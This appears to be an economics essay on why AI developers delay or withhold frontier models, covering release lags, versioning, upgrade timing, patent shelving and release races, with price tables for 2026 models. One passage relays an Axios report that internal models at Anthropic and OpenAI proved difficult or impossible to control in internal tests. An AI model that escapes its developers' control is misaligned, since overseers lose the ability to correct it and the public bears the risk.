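| GPT-2, full version | Unknown; announced February 2019 | Research partners, May 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months from announcement | Possible misuse |
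| Google's LaMDA | Unknown; announced May 2021 | August 2022 | March 2023, as Bard, by waiting list | 22 months from announcement | Reliability and reputation |
| First Claude | Unknown; trained spring 2022 | Testing partners before launch | March 2023, on request | About a year from training | Safety research; not speeding up AI progress |
| GPT-4 | Unknown; pretraining ended August 2022 | February 2023, in Bing | March 2023 | 7 months from end of pretraining | Adjusting and testing its behaviour |
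| o1 | Unknown; Q* existed by November 2023 | None known | September 2024 | 10 months from an early form of the work | None known |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Between spring and July 2025 | None known | Perhaps December 2025, as GPT-5.2 | About 5 months from announcement | Still experimental; needed polish |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 3.5 months from first internal use | Hacking ability |
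| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 2 September 2026 | None known | Unclear | At least 12 weeks from first known use, if nothing equal is public | Working on a responsible release |
| Research version of Claude | By November 2026 | None known | None known by 24 November | Unknown | None known |

The lags seem to have shortened, from between seven months and almost two years for the early models to about four months for the recent ones. Some of this comes from the choice of starting dates. GPT-4's seven months begin at the end of pretraining, while Mythos Preview's three and a half begin later, when staff received a version that had already had some training and passed a safety review. Anthropic has not said when it finished pretraining Mythos. Measured from that date, the lag would be longer, and it could be almost as long as GPT-4's.

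The data on recent lags are also incomplete. A model held since the summer of 2026 can't yet have a lag of ten months, and a model that a company never releases has no lag at all, which is why Anthropic's Model 2 isn't in the table. Measuring only the models that have been released therefore tends to make recent lags look shorter than they are.

### Short lags and a large gap

Buck and Anders, writing while Mythos was still restricted to partners, thought that AI companies "tend to publicly deploy their models fairly quickly" after training and testing them, largely because competition had grown. They thought OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it had with GPT-4. They treated Mythos as only a partial exception, because Anthropic published test results soon after putting the model into use, which gave researchers elsewhere some idea of what it could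 do.

Their headline estimate was that working inside an AI company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This covers much more than the delay before release, though people sometimes treat such figures as a release lag. Buck was asking what a well-connected safety researcher would learn by joining a company, including how it trains its models to behave and whether its leaders can be trusted. He considered early knowledge of capabilities secondary. Someone without his contacts would be further behind, and someone who joins one company still has to wait for news of the others.

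Delaney and Acharya had argued almost the reverse in August 2025. They wrote that companies were increasingly keeping AI systems considerably more capable than public ones to themselves, and they expected the gap to grow as AI became useful for research. Their main example was the olympiad model. One case could not establish a trend, and DeepSeek's release three months later made the example less striking. Events in the autumn of 2026 have fit their argument better.

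The Axios report of 24 November contains the strongest claim so far that the gap has become large. People familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the companies' far more powerful unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff were debating whether to stop public releases of future frontier models, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. According to the report, though, internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

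The report's two dozen sources are spread across two rival companies, so they are unlikely to be just a few disgruntled employees. But they are anonymous, and the report gives no test scores, no dates of first use, and no model names beyond the mathematics examples. "Far more powerful" could mean six months of ordinary progress or several years of it. The sources may also have reasons to stress a model's power, if they believe it is too dangerous to release or if their employer has just gone public or hopes to. The published proofs are better evidence that the gap is real, at least in mathematics, because anyone can check them.

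The companies did not deny this in the replies Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this puts it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Delaying pretraining holds back underlying capability as well as public capability, so it need not widen the gap between them.

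Buck and Anders could have been right about the lags and Mills's sources right about the gap, since faster internal progress widens the gap between internal and released models even when the lag before release stays the same. Mills's sources described recent breakthroughs that had shocked researchers, and OpenAI wrote of a step change in performance. Both accounts suggest that a burst of internal progress explains at least part of the gap, and neither implies that the companies waited longer than usual.

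Buck and Anders expected the trend towards shorter lags to reverse if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it well ahead of its rivals. By November 2026 two companies had remarkable unreleased models, which isn't quite that situation. OpenAI's mathematics model will be a fairly good test of whether the trend is reversing. If the public has no model as strong by April 2027, the lag will be seven months from the model's first known use, already as long as GPT-4's lag from the end of pretraining.

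## Selling weaker versions and spacing out upgrades

Developers have mostly attributed their delays to safety concerns, reputational risk or unfinished work, but profit could be another reason. Companies in many industries deliberately sell weaker products than they could, and some hold back an improvement for a while before selling it. If AI developers did the same, a large advance might reach the public in small steps.

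Spacing out upgrades can hold back the public frontier, because a company keeps its best product off the market for a time. Selling several versions side by side, which economists call versioning, does not have this effect because the best product stays on sale.

### A bank, a student and a weakened model

Suppose a developer has two possible customers, a bank and a student. The full model is worth 10 to the bank and 4 to the student. The developer can also offer a weakened version, worth 5 to the bank and 3 to the student. Neither version costs anything to serve.

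If the developer sells only the full model, it can charge 10 and sell only to the bank, or charge 4 and earn 8 by selling to both customers. The most it can earn is therefore 10.

Now suppose the developer also offers the weak version for 3, the most the student will pay. It can no longer charge the bank 10 for the full model, because the bank would gain nothing at that price and could come out 2 ahead by buying the weak version instead. The full model must also leave the bank at least 2 ahead, so the developer can charge at most 8 for it. The bank pays 8, the student pays 3, and the developer earns 11.

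Nobody loses from this. The bank pays 2 less than before, the developer earns 1 more, and the student gains too if the developer cuts the lower price slightly. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, showed that a manufacturer can leave everyone better off by damaging some of its products to charge different prices.

The developer would still sell the full model. The weak version alone earns at most 6, and the bank, the most valuable customer, will pay most for the full model.

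Versioning is the best plan in this example only if the ratio of students to banks is between two-thirds and four. If the ratio is higher, the developer should sell everyone the full model for 4, and if it is lower, it should ignore the students and charge the banks 10. The developer sells the full model in all three cases.

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, apply the same reasoning to delay. In their example, a seller has 40 impatient customers, who value information at $100 now or $40 later, and 60 patient ones, who value it at $50 now or $30 later. Selling one version at one price earns at most $5,000. Selling immediate access for $90 and delayed access for $30 earns $5,400. Anyone who pays $90 gets the information at once, so this kind of delay is not a release lag.

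### Why the top customer gets full quality

*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) analyzes the general case of a monopolist that can offer any range of qualities. In the model, the seller knows how tastes vary across the market but not what any particular buyer's tastes are. Each buyer takes one unit, and each further improvement in quality costs more than the last.

The customer who cares most about quality gets the same quality as in a competitive market, and every other buyer gets lower quality. If the seller starts by offering a low-value customer the quality a competitive market would provide, lowering it slightly costs the seller almost nothing on that sale, because the last bit of quality was barely worth what it cost to provide. But the cheaper version becomes less tempting to customers who care more about quality, so the seller can charge them more. The seller has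 no reason to weaken the top product, because no customer cares more about quality than the one who buys it.

The loss of quality for customers below the top of the range can be large. In one of Mussa and Rosen's examples, where customers' taste for quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, the monopolist serves only half the customers that a competitive market would. A customer three-quarters of the way up the range gets two-thirds of the quality they would get in a competitive market.

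In this theory, the "full quality" version may be worse than the best product the seller can make. Suppose the full model in the earlier example costs 7 per customer to serve and the weak one costs 1. The developer then makes a profit of 3 by selling only the full model, 3 by selling both, and 4 by selling only the weak one, so it would keep the full model off the market. A competitive market would too, because the bank gains only 5 from the better model, which costs 6 more to serve. The developer might still use the full model internally, for example as the teacher in distillation. Developers can therefore keep their best model private because it costs too much to run, but the theory doesn't predict that they would do so in order to charge customers different prices.

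### When it pays to damage a product

Some weaker versions are no cheaper to make. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its other model. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), PC Magazine found that the cheaper printer was identical to the other except for a few extra chips, which IBM had added to slow it down.

*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a DVD player that could play European discs, but Sharp sold it with a plastic cover on the remote control that hid the necessary button. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover. McAfee also tested a rumour about FedEx by posting next-day and second-day packages to four places at once. Three of the second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled in one day, as the next-day packages had.

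McAfee worked out when selling a weaker version raises profit if both versions cost the same to supply. The weak version's value to a customer minus that cost, divided by the full version's value minus that cost, must be lower for customers who value the full version more. This ratio is three-quarters for the student in the earlier example and a half for the bank, so the condition holds. If the weak version were worth half the full one to both, the student would pay only 2 for it and the bank would then pay at most 7 for the full model. The developer would earn 9, less than the 10 it could earn by selling only the full model to the bank.

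An effective damaged version therefore keeps the basic functions and removes those that only high-value customers want. In Mussa and Rosen's model, a drop in quality lowers every customer's willingness to pay by the same percentage, so the monopolist offers weaker versions only because quality is expensive to produce.

*When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives a simpler rule for products whose running cost doesn't depend on quality. For each version, the seller finds the market share that would be most profitable if that version were the only one on sale. Versioning raises profit when this share is larger for the weak version. In the example, a seller offering only the full model would sell it just to the bank, while a seller offering only the weak model would sell it to both customers.

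### AI price lists in autumn 2026

AI developers use versioning openly. The table lists what software developers pay, in dollars per million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), first for text sent to the model and then for text it produces. Anthropic's prices come from its model price list. Astra's price comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and prices for the other two OpenAI models come from Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a vendor's guide from October. OpenAI has since released newer versions of Astra and Sol.

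| Place in range | Anthropic | Price | OpenAI | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| Upper middle | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | | |
| Middle | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 |
| Small | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |

Anthropic's top model costs 80 times as much per token as its cheapest, and for OpenAI the ratio is 100. Part of the gap reflects running costs rather than price discrimination. Smaller models generally take less computing to run, so competing companies would charge less for them even if none had any power over prices. Without knowing the running costs, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference is profit.

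Options on a single model are closer to the textbook cases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Anthropic's September price list, *Claude Model Pricing*, gives a 50% discount on Opus 5 for batch processing, which is slower. This pricing looks a lot like Shapiro and Varian's example of patient and impatient customers, although the cost of serving each group probably differs here too, since a company can run batch jobs when its chips would otherwise be idle.

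Subscriptions also limit which models people can use and how much. Anthropic's plan comparison lists only Sonnet and Haiku for free users. Pro adds Opus, Max allows five times as much use as Pro, and Ultra allows ten times as much each week. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers have to pay for it separately by use. In ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the medium to extra-high settings of GPT-6 on Sol and keeps Astra for the Pro setting. Yotta Labs lists Astra on the $100 and $200 plans, with a cap on messages.

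These limits also ration scarce computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, Anthropic ended a period of bonus use in July, which cut regular limits by a third, and allowed only half of what remained to be used on Fable. Pro subscribers effectively lost access to Fable beyond a one-time credit of $100. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage. But a company with plenty of spare chips might have set similar limits to push heavy users towards more expensive plans, so we can't tell from the limits alone whether the reason was a shortage or a sales strategy.

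In either case, anyone who will pay enough can still use the best model on the list, so the cheaper tiers don't move the public frontier. For people on free plans, the frontier is the best model that the company gives away. Someone who judged Anthropic's progress by the free version of Claude would be judging it by Sonnet, two places below the top of the range.

### Fable and Mythos at the same price

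Anthropic's Fable, which is Mythos with extra safeguards on hacking and biology, looks at first like a damaged good. By McAfee's reasoning, this design could be profitable, since security firms might pay a lot for abilities most customers never use.

Anthropic's prices don't fit that explanation. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 also has the same prices as Fable 5.2, according to CloudZero, which tracks cloud spending. A seller that damages a product to reach poorer customers has to charge less for the damaged version, and Anthropic doesn't. Ordinary customers also can't get the fuller version by paying more, and security teams and life scientists have to apply for it through verification programmes. Safety explains this arrangement much better than price discrimination does.

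OpenAI's prices for a specialist security model look more like versioning. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Cyber at $12.50 and $75, above even Astra, while the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 and $20 under a temporary promotion. Customers who most need hacking skills may be willing to pay more for them. The specialist model could also cost more to run or supervise.

### Products that compete with their own successors

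Economists have a separate theory about why a company might wait between upgrades to durable goods, which are products that buyers keep using, such as cars or packaged software.

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, considered a simpler problem, in which the product never improves. His example, which VoxEU retells, is a monopolist who owns all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell some of it at a high price and keep the rest off the market. But after the first sales, the owner can profit by selling more at a lower price. Buyers who expect this refuse to pay the high price, so the owner ends up charging about as much as competing sellers would.

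The same thing could happen to the developer with two customers if it sold its full model outright, as a file that works forever. The bank would pay 10 today only if it believed the price would stay at 10. But once the bank has bought, the developer will want to cut the price to 4 to sell to the student. If the bank expects that and can easily wait, it won't pay much more than 4, and the developer earns about 8 instead of 10.

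Coase's result holds only if buyers foresee the price cuts and the seller can make them quickly and can't commit not to. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, added that the cost of each extra unit must be constant. If that cost rises with output, the monopolist eventually produces the amount that is best for society, but takes longer to do so.

An improved product competes with the old copies that customers already own. *Upgrades, Tradeins, and Buybacks* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1998) studies two forms of this problem. Textbook buyers are anonymous and can resell their copies, so a publisher may want to buy back old editions, or even keep printing them, after a new one appears. Software buyers in the model can't resell but can prove that they own the old version, so the company can offer them a discount on the upgrade.

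Fishman and Rob (2000), in *Product innovation by a durable-good monopoly*, found that a monopolist brings out new models less often than would be best for the company and its customers together. If the company can make its products wear out sooner or give discounts to repeat customers, it earns more and releases new models at the best rate.

The delay comes from what customers will pay. In Fishman and Rob (1997), in *Product Durability and Innovations*, all customers are alike and own one unit at a time, and each launch has a fixed cost. If a new model adds g to the yearly value of the product, and later models build on it, that improvement is worth g/r in total, where r is the interest rate. But the owner of an old model pays only for the improvement, and only for the t years until the next model:

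price of upgrade = g × (1 − e^(−rt)) / r

If interest is 10% a year and a new model comes out every two years, the seller collects about 18% of an improvement's lasting value, so it has less reason to pay for frequent launches.

In other models of durable goods, durability doesn't always slow upgrades down. *Innovation and the Durable Goods Monopolist* finds that a software company whose product has saturated the market can be tempted to release new versions too often, even though this reduces its own profit. In an estimated model of the computer-chip industry, Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?*, found that chip quality would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had not faced AMD. Even a monopolist has to give owners of its old chips a reason to buy again.

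### Renting out AI models

Most frontier developers rent out their models by the month or by the token instead of selling them as durable goods. When a subscription ends, the customer has no old model to keep using, so the developer can charge for the whole service again instead of only for the latest improvement.

Renting out models instead of selling them removes most of the reason to hold upgrades back. Fishman and Rob found that a monopolist that rents out its products introduces new ones at the best rate for society. It still saves up improvements to limit launch costs, but it has no other reason to wait. A new model takes customers from the company's existing one (the replacement effect), but the company can change the old model's price or retire it, which a seller can't do with copies people already own.

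Holding back a finished model to make progress look gradual would also be expensive. Suppose the developer in the first example rents out its models, and the values are now per month. If it offers both versions from the start, it earns 11 in each of the first two months. If it offers only the weak version until the second month, it earns 6 and then 11. The delay costs it 5, and customers don't pay extra later to make up for it.

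Anthropic doesn't appear to be spacing out its upgrades. It released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 about three months later and Fable 5.2 in November, with a 20% cut in the price per token. All three are available on every paid plan. Despite the price cut, CloudZero notes that the cost of finishing a task at maximum effort roughly doubled. But new subscribers have little reason to wait for the next model, since it will probably be available on the same plan.

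Competition could explain this pace just as well as renting does. Fishman and Rob's 1997 paper has two rivals instead of one monopolist, and they release new models too often when they rent out their products. Either company can release an improved model if it pays the launch cost, so the leader has to release often enough that the other would lose money by overtaking it. If the rivals sold durable products instead, customers would pay less for each new model, so the pressure to release early would be weaker and the pace could be too fast or too slow.

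This model doesn't fit AI closely. In it, one company makes every release and stays ahead forever, whereas the lead among AI developers has changed many times since GPT-4. Its customers are also identical, so the company has no reason to offer cheaper tiers. Its comparison between renting and selling is more useful here, because a customer with nothing to fall back on will pay more for a new AI model whichever company makes it.

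Open-weight models are the main exception, because someone who downloads one can keep using it without paying its developer again, much as if they had bought a durable product. The developer's next paid model then has to be enough of an improvement that people who already have the free one will pay for it. Rivals face the same problem, because their customers can download the free model too.

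## Shelving inventions and leaving patents unused

A company can also hold back an invention it has no plan to sell. If AI developers did this to protect their existing models, the public would never get some advances, rather than getting them late or in a weaker form. Economists have studied this behaviour since the 1960s, mainly in patents and medicines. They have found some convincing cases, but companies more often leave an invention unused because it is unfinished or has failed.

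### Arrow's replacement effect

Suppose a monopolist expects to earn 90 from its current product. It has invented a better one that would raise its total earnings to 95 but cost 10 to launch. Earnings would rise by only 5 because most buyers of the new product would otherwise have bought the old one, so the monopolist does better by not launching. A newcomer with the same invention has no old sales to lose, so everything the new product earns is a gain. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because its new profits partly replace profits it already had.

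Arrow (1962) made this argument in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* about inventions that lower the cost of making a product. He compared a monopolist that invents for itself with an outside inventor who charges royalties to a competitive industry. For example, suppose each unit costs 14 to make and the number of units customers buy is 20 minus the price. Competing firms would charge 14, sell 6 units and make no profit. A monopolist would charge 17, sell 3 and earn 9.

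| | Invention cuts cost to 12 | Invention cuts cost to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's profit before | 9 | 9 |
| Monopolist's profit after | 16 | 64 |
| Monopolist's gain | 7 | 55 |
| Outside inventor's royalties | 12 | 64 |

For the smaller invention, the outside inventor can charge the competing firms 2 on each of their 6 units. For the larger one, the inventor can set a royalty that leads to the price a monopolist would choose, and so collects the whole monopoly profit. The monopolist gains less in both cases, but the shortfall is never more than the 9 it was already earning, so it is much smaller relative to the gain from a large invention. The outside inventor earns 1.7 times the monopolist's gain from the small invention, but less than 1.2 times its gain from the large one.

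Existing profits therefore give a company more reason to shelve a small improvement than a large one. A company that reasoned this way would release only the large ones, so its public progress would come in larger jumps than its research. An AI developer that waits to release a new model until it is much better than the last one produces the same pattern.

Arrow's comparison doesn't apply to every new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes a model in which a monopolist has more reason to introduce a better product than a newcomer that would have to compete with the seller of the old one. The monopolist can set the prices of both products together, while the newcomer risks its rival cutting the price of the old one.

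### Buying a patent to keep it unused

The monopolist in the first example may still want a patent on the product it won't launch. Suppose an entrant with the patent would launch the product and earn 35 after its costs, and that competition would reduce the monopolist's earnings from 90 to 40. The patent is worth 35 to the entrant, but the monopolist would pay up to 50 to avoid this loss, so it outbids the entrant and shelves the invention.

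Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. It doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because two competing firms usually earn less together than one monopolist (75 instead of 90 in the example). The monopolist therefore loses more from the entrant's arrival than the entrant gains.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that Gilbert and Newbery had assumed the winner of a patent could not sell it. If the entrant wins and launches, the two firms earn 75 in total, but if it sells the patent to the monopolist, they have 90 to share. Splitting the extra 15 equally gives a price of 42.5. The monopolist would then pay at most 42.5 to invent the product first, because it could buy the patent later for that price, and the entrant would spend up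 to the same amount, because it could sell the patent for that price. Their incentives are equal, so the firm with lower research costs wins, and Salant concluded that preemptive patenting never occurs.

Customers still don't get the new product in this example, because after the sale one firm owns both the old product and the new patent, and it would still have to spend 10 to gain 5. Under Salant's reply, the monopolist no longer has a reason to win the patent race, but it still has a reason to shelve the invention.

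Gilbert and Newbery answered that firms that can trade patents can also trade research, so the monopolist could hire the entrant's laboratory at the start and patent the invention itself. Competition authorities might also forbid a sale that preserves a monopoly, in which case the original argument would apply again.

Jennifer Reinganum reached a different result in 1983 by making the research uncertain. In her model, the monopolist keeps earning its usual profit until somebody succeeds, so faster research ends that profit sooner. An entrant has no existing profit to lose, so for a sufficiently large invention it spends more on research and is more likely to win. Some of the disagreement comes from the order of moves, because Gilbert and Newbery let the monopolist commit in advance to outspending any challenger, while Reinganum had both sides choose at once.

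Whether a firm buys a patent to shelve it also depends on how useful the invention is. In *Acquisition for Sleep*, Persson, Norbäck and Olofsson (2019) model an inventor who can either enter a market or sell a cost-cutting patent to one of the firms already there. If the invention is only slightly useful, the inventor would earn little by entering, and an established firm buys the patent and shelves it. If it is more useful, the inventor can earn more by entering than any firm would pay to keep it off the market, so the inventor enters. If it is more useful still, an established firm buys the patent and uses it.

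A small inventor can also make shelving harder by licensing the invention before talking to the monopolist. In Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017), *Bargaining in Patent Licensing with Inefficient Outcomes*, the inventor sometimes does this to get a better deal, because the monopolist then stands to lose more if the talks fail. Once a licensee is selling the product, the monopolist can only limit further competition. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao cite Keurig, which owned a patent on single-serve coffee pods, as a real example, though they admit it is not a perfect match. Keurig sold four licences in 2001, before Green Mountain Coffee Roasters had bought the whole company. Green Mountain later also bought the four licensees.

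### Hard-disk makers and their older drives

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Mitsuru Igami, 2017) measured how much the replacement effect encourages established firms to delay a new product and how much the threat of entry encourages them to hurry. It studied the hard-disk industry of the 1980s and 1990s, when manufacturers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Firms that already sold the larger drives were slower than new firms to offer the smaller ones. Igami fitted a model of the firms' decisions to the industry's history, then used it to estimate what they would have done without each incentive.

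The established firms had strong reasons to innovate before their rivals did, and innovating cost them less than it cost newcomers. But they were reluctant to take sales from their own older drives, and this reluctance explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between them and the new firms.

The disk drive industry is a closer parallel to AI than most of the evidence on patents, because drives improved quickly and many firms made them. It also shows that one firm's reluctance may matter little to customers. New companies sold 3.5-inch drives anyway, so the older firms' caution probably affected who supplied the drives more than whether people could buy them.

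### Why companies leave patents unused

Surveys of inventors give some idea of how common deliberate shelving is. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016) surveyed US-based inventors about a random sample of patents first filed between 2000 and 2003. The sample included only inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, which leaves out many that their owners didn't think were worth the expense. About a third of the inventors who could be reached replied.

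Four to seven years after applying, the owners had commercialised 55% of the patents by using them in a product or process, licensing them or founding a company based on them. The inventors could give more than one reason why a patent was unused. For 48% of the unused patents, they said the firm was still exploring possible uses. For 30%, they said changes in technology or the market had made the invention less valuable.

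Owners left 17% of all the patents unused at least partly to block rivals or stop them from inventing around another patent. Most of these patents also faced practical obstacles, such as a missing complementary technology or a shrinking line of business. Owners left only 3% of all the patents unused purely to keep competitors away.

Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016), in *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, ran a much larger survey. Inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, the US and Japan answered questions about 22,567 European patent applications, a response rate of 20%. The main analysis covers about 8,100 company patents that were granted or still pending. Owners used 60.6% of them. Another 26.3% were unused, with blocking as an important motive, and the remaining 13.1% were unused without that motive. Torrisi and colleagues call only this last group "sleeping patents",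 though other writers use the term for any patent that its owner neither uses nor licenses.

The two surveys agree fairly well on how many patents owners use but much less on how many they hold to block rivals. Torrisi and colleagues asked why the owner had applied for the patent, while Walsh and colleagues also asked why it was unused. A company may file a patent to block a rival but leave it unused because the technology failed. In the American survey, 59% of the patents with a strong blocking motive were used commercially. The 26.3% figure therefore probably overstates how often owners left a patent unused to block a rival.

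Inventors may also not know why their employers shelved a patent. An earlier European survey, *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007), compared inventors' and managers' answers about the value of 354 French patents and found that inventors overestimated it slightly. That is mildly reassuring, but an inventor can judge a patent's value well without knowing the company's reasons for not using it.

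The surveys mostly suggest that competition encourages blocking, even though there is little point in suppressing a technology that rivals can easily replace. Walsh and colleagues estimate that owners in the most competitive industry are about 25 percentage points less likely to use a patent than owners in the least competitive one. They are 5 points more likely to hold it for blocking, a smaller increase than for either unfinished or failed inventions. In the survey by Torrisi and colleagues, patents that several parties had competed to obtain were more likely to be unused blocking patents and less likely to be sleeping ones. Having a single competitor, however, was associated with more commercial use.

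Companies with many rivals also have more need to protect the products they do sell. In the 1940s, du Pont patented over 200 substitutes for nylon to protect it from competition. Walsh and colleagues found that owners were more likely to commercialise technically important patents, and suggest that many blocking patents cover the "also ran" solutions. If they are right, most blocking may weaken competition by keeping second-best alternatives off the market, but it doesn't hold back the most capable product, which the company sells.

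### Killer acquisitions and Gilead's HIV drug

Medicines provide better evidence that companies shelve useful inventions, because researchers can follow each drug project through development. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examined what happened to projects after another company bought their developer. A draft of the paper describes a dataset of more than 35,000 projects. If buyers only wanted to obtain promising drugs, they would have no obvious reason to neglect those that compete with their own.

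In a 2020 presentation, Cunningham and colleagues reported that the development rate fell by 23.4% for acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own portfolio. The effect was strongest where the buyer faced little competition or its patents were far from expiring. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of pharmaceutical acquisitions, or about 50 a year, are "killer acquisitions", meant to end a rival project. These acquisitions also tend to fall just below the thresholds for antitrust scrutiny.

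The estimate comes from a statistical pattern, since companies don't announce that they are buying a drug to stop its development. Persson and colleagues cite the example of Questcor, which sold the hormone drug Acthar. In 2013 it bought the US development rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor, and then didn't develop it.

A company can also shelve a drug it invented itself, and patients have accused Gilead of doing so. Gilead has sold the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, or TDF, since 2001. It was also developing tenofovir alafenamide, or TAF, which delivers the same active ingredient at a much lower dose and is generally easier on the kidneys and bones. It stopped that work in 2004 and later resumed it. US regulators approved the first product containing TAF in November 2015.

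Roughly 24,000 patients suing Gilead in California allege that when it stopped developing TAF, it already had reason to think the drug was safer than TDF, and that it delayed TAF to earn as much as it could from TDF while the older drug was still under patent. Gilead says it stopped because TAF didn't look different enough from TDF to justify further development. In January 2024 a California appeal court allowed the patients' negligence claim to proceed. It ruled that the law permits such a claim, but did not find that Gilead had shelved TAF to protect its profits. The state's supreme court later agreed to review the decision.

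The alleged plan would make sense under Arrow's theory. While patents protect an old drug, a new one mostly replaces sales the company would have made anyway. When cheap copies are about to take those sales, the company has much less to lose by launching the new drug. If this happened, patients got the improvement in one step, years later than they could have.

### Shelving an AI model

As Tauman and colleagues point out, a company gains from owning a technology it won't use only if owning it keeps others from using it. A patent can do that, but an unreleased AI model can't, because rivals can train their own model of similar ability without the first developer's permission.

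In the earlier example, the monopolist refused to spend 10 to raise its earnings from 90 to 95. Now suppose an entrant is about to launch a similar product whatever the monopolist does. The monopolist will earn 40 if it shelves its own version and, say, 55 if it launches. Launching now adds 15 to its earnings at a cost of 10, so shelving is no longer the more profitable choice.

Buying out several rivals could cost a monopolist more than it gains. Keeping all entrants out is worth 50 to the monopolist, and one entrant would sell its patent for anything above 35. If two entrants had separate inventions, each good enough to enter the market, the monopolist would have to pay at least 70 to stop both. An AI developer would face the same problem with every company able to train a frontier model, and new ones could appear after it had paid off the first few.

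Shelved models also lose their value quickly. Gilead's patents protected TDF for more than a decade, whereas DeepSeek matched OpenAI's olympiad result in about four months. The patent surveys suggest that blocking is less useful in fast-moving industries. Walsh and colleagues found that blocking was a reason for leaving 34% of unused patents idle in industries where competitors respond quickly, compared with 45% in slower ones. Torrisi and colleagues found that unused blocking patents were less common in information technology than in pharmaceuticals, after allowing for other differences.

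In the killer-acquisition results, the effect was also concentrated in markets with little competition. A large AI company might still buy a small one and drop its product, particularly in a specialised market with few suppliers. Keeping general AI capabilities off the market this way would be much harder.

Arrow would probably have treated today's leading AI developers as competitors. He considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition than to monopoly if other firms were free to enter with their own inventions, and no developer has kept the lead for long since GPT-4.

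Google's delay in releasing LaMDA is perhaps the AI case that best fits the replacement effect. Google earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and people who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on those ads. Google's managers instead cited the risk to its reputation, which could have been the real reason. But Google stopped waiting soon after ChatGPT appeared. A company protecting its search business would have done the same, because keeping LaMDA private no longer protected that business once people could use ChatGPT.

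Most unreleased models are probably held back for more ordinary reasons. Nearly half of the unused patents in the American survey belonged to firms that were still looking for a use, and many others had failed or become outdated. Anthropic's exploratory Model 2 fits this pattern, though "shelved" would be misleading because staff used it heavily. Patent offices also publish inventions, so competitors can read about an unused one and look for a way around it, whereas outsiders may never learn that an unreleased model exists.

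Shelving would become more attractive if one developer got so far ahead that nobody else could catch up for years. That developer would be much more like the monopolist in the first example, and could decide that a small improvement wasn't worth the cost of a launch. Shelving a very large improvement would still be hard to justify for commercial reasons alone, since the new profits would be much larger than the ones they replaced.

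## Racing to release before rivals do

A developer that has decided to sell a model must still choose how long to improve it before releasing it. Waiting produces a better product but gives rivals more time to launch. This tradeoff helps determine whether competition leads to small, early releases or large, late ones.

### The waiting rule

Suppose another month of work would raise what a developer earns from a model by 10%, but a rival launching a similar model during that month would cut those earnings by 60%. If the chance of a rival launch is 25%, the expected loss is 15%, which is more than the gain, so the developer should release now. If the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is 6%, and the developer should wait.

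Money earned later is also worth a little less than money earned today. Let g be the monthly gain from improving the model, h the chance that a rival overtakes it that month, d the share of its value the developer would then lose, and r the monthly interest rate. A month's wait multiplies the model's value by about 1 + g − hd − r, so the developer should wait as long as

g > h × d + r

In the example, ignoring interest, the break-even chance of being overtaken is one in six. Interest of 1% a month lowers it to 15%.

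The loss d includes only what the developer could have kept by releasing first. If the rival's launch would take the same customers either way, the developer loses nothing by waiting. Similarly, g includes only improvements that the developer can't deliver after launch. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can release one now and replace it next month, so it often has little to gain by waiting. Competition should therefore lead to frequent, small releases when models are easy to replace.

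Some launches are harder to undo, and the developer may not know how good the model will become. Both facts give it a reason to wait longer than the simple rule implies. *Real Option AI* (2025) models a company that can choose between cheap, reversible patches and costlier, hard-to-reverse changes. It predicts frequent small patches, with long quiet spells that end in visible jumps.

### Why rivals release too early

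The chance h is not fixed, because the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose two developers both plan to release in month six, and whoever is first wins most of the customers. One of them would do better to release in month five, so the other plans for month four, and so on. The dates stop getting earlier only when being first with a poor product is worth no more than being second with a good one.

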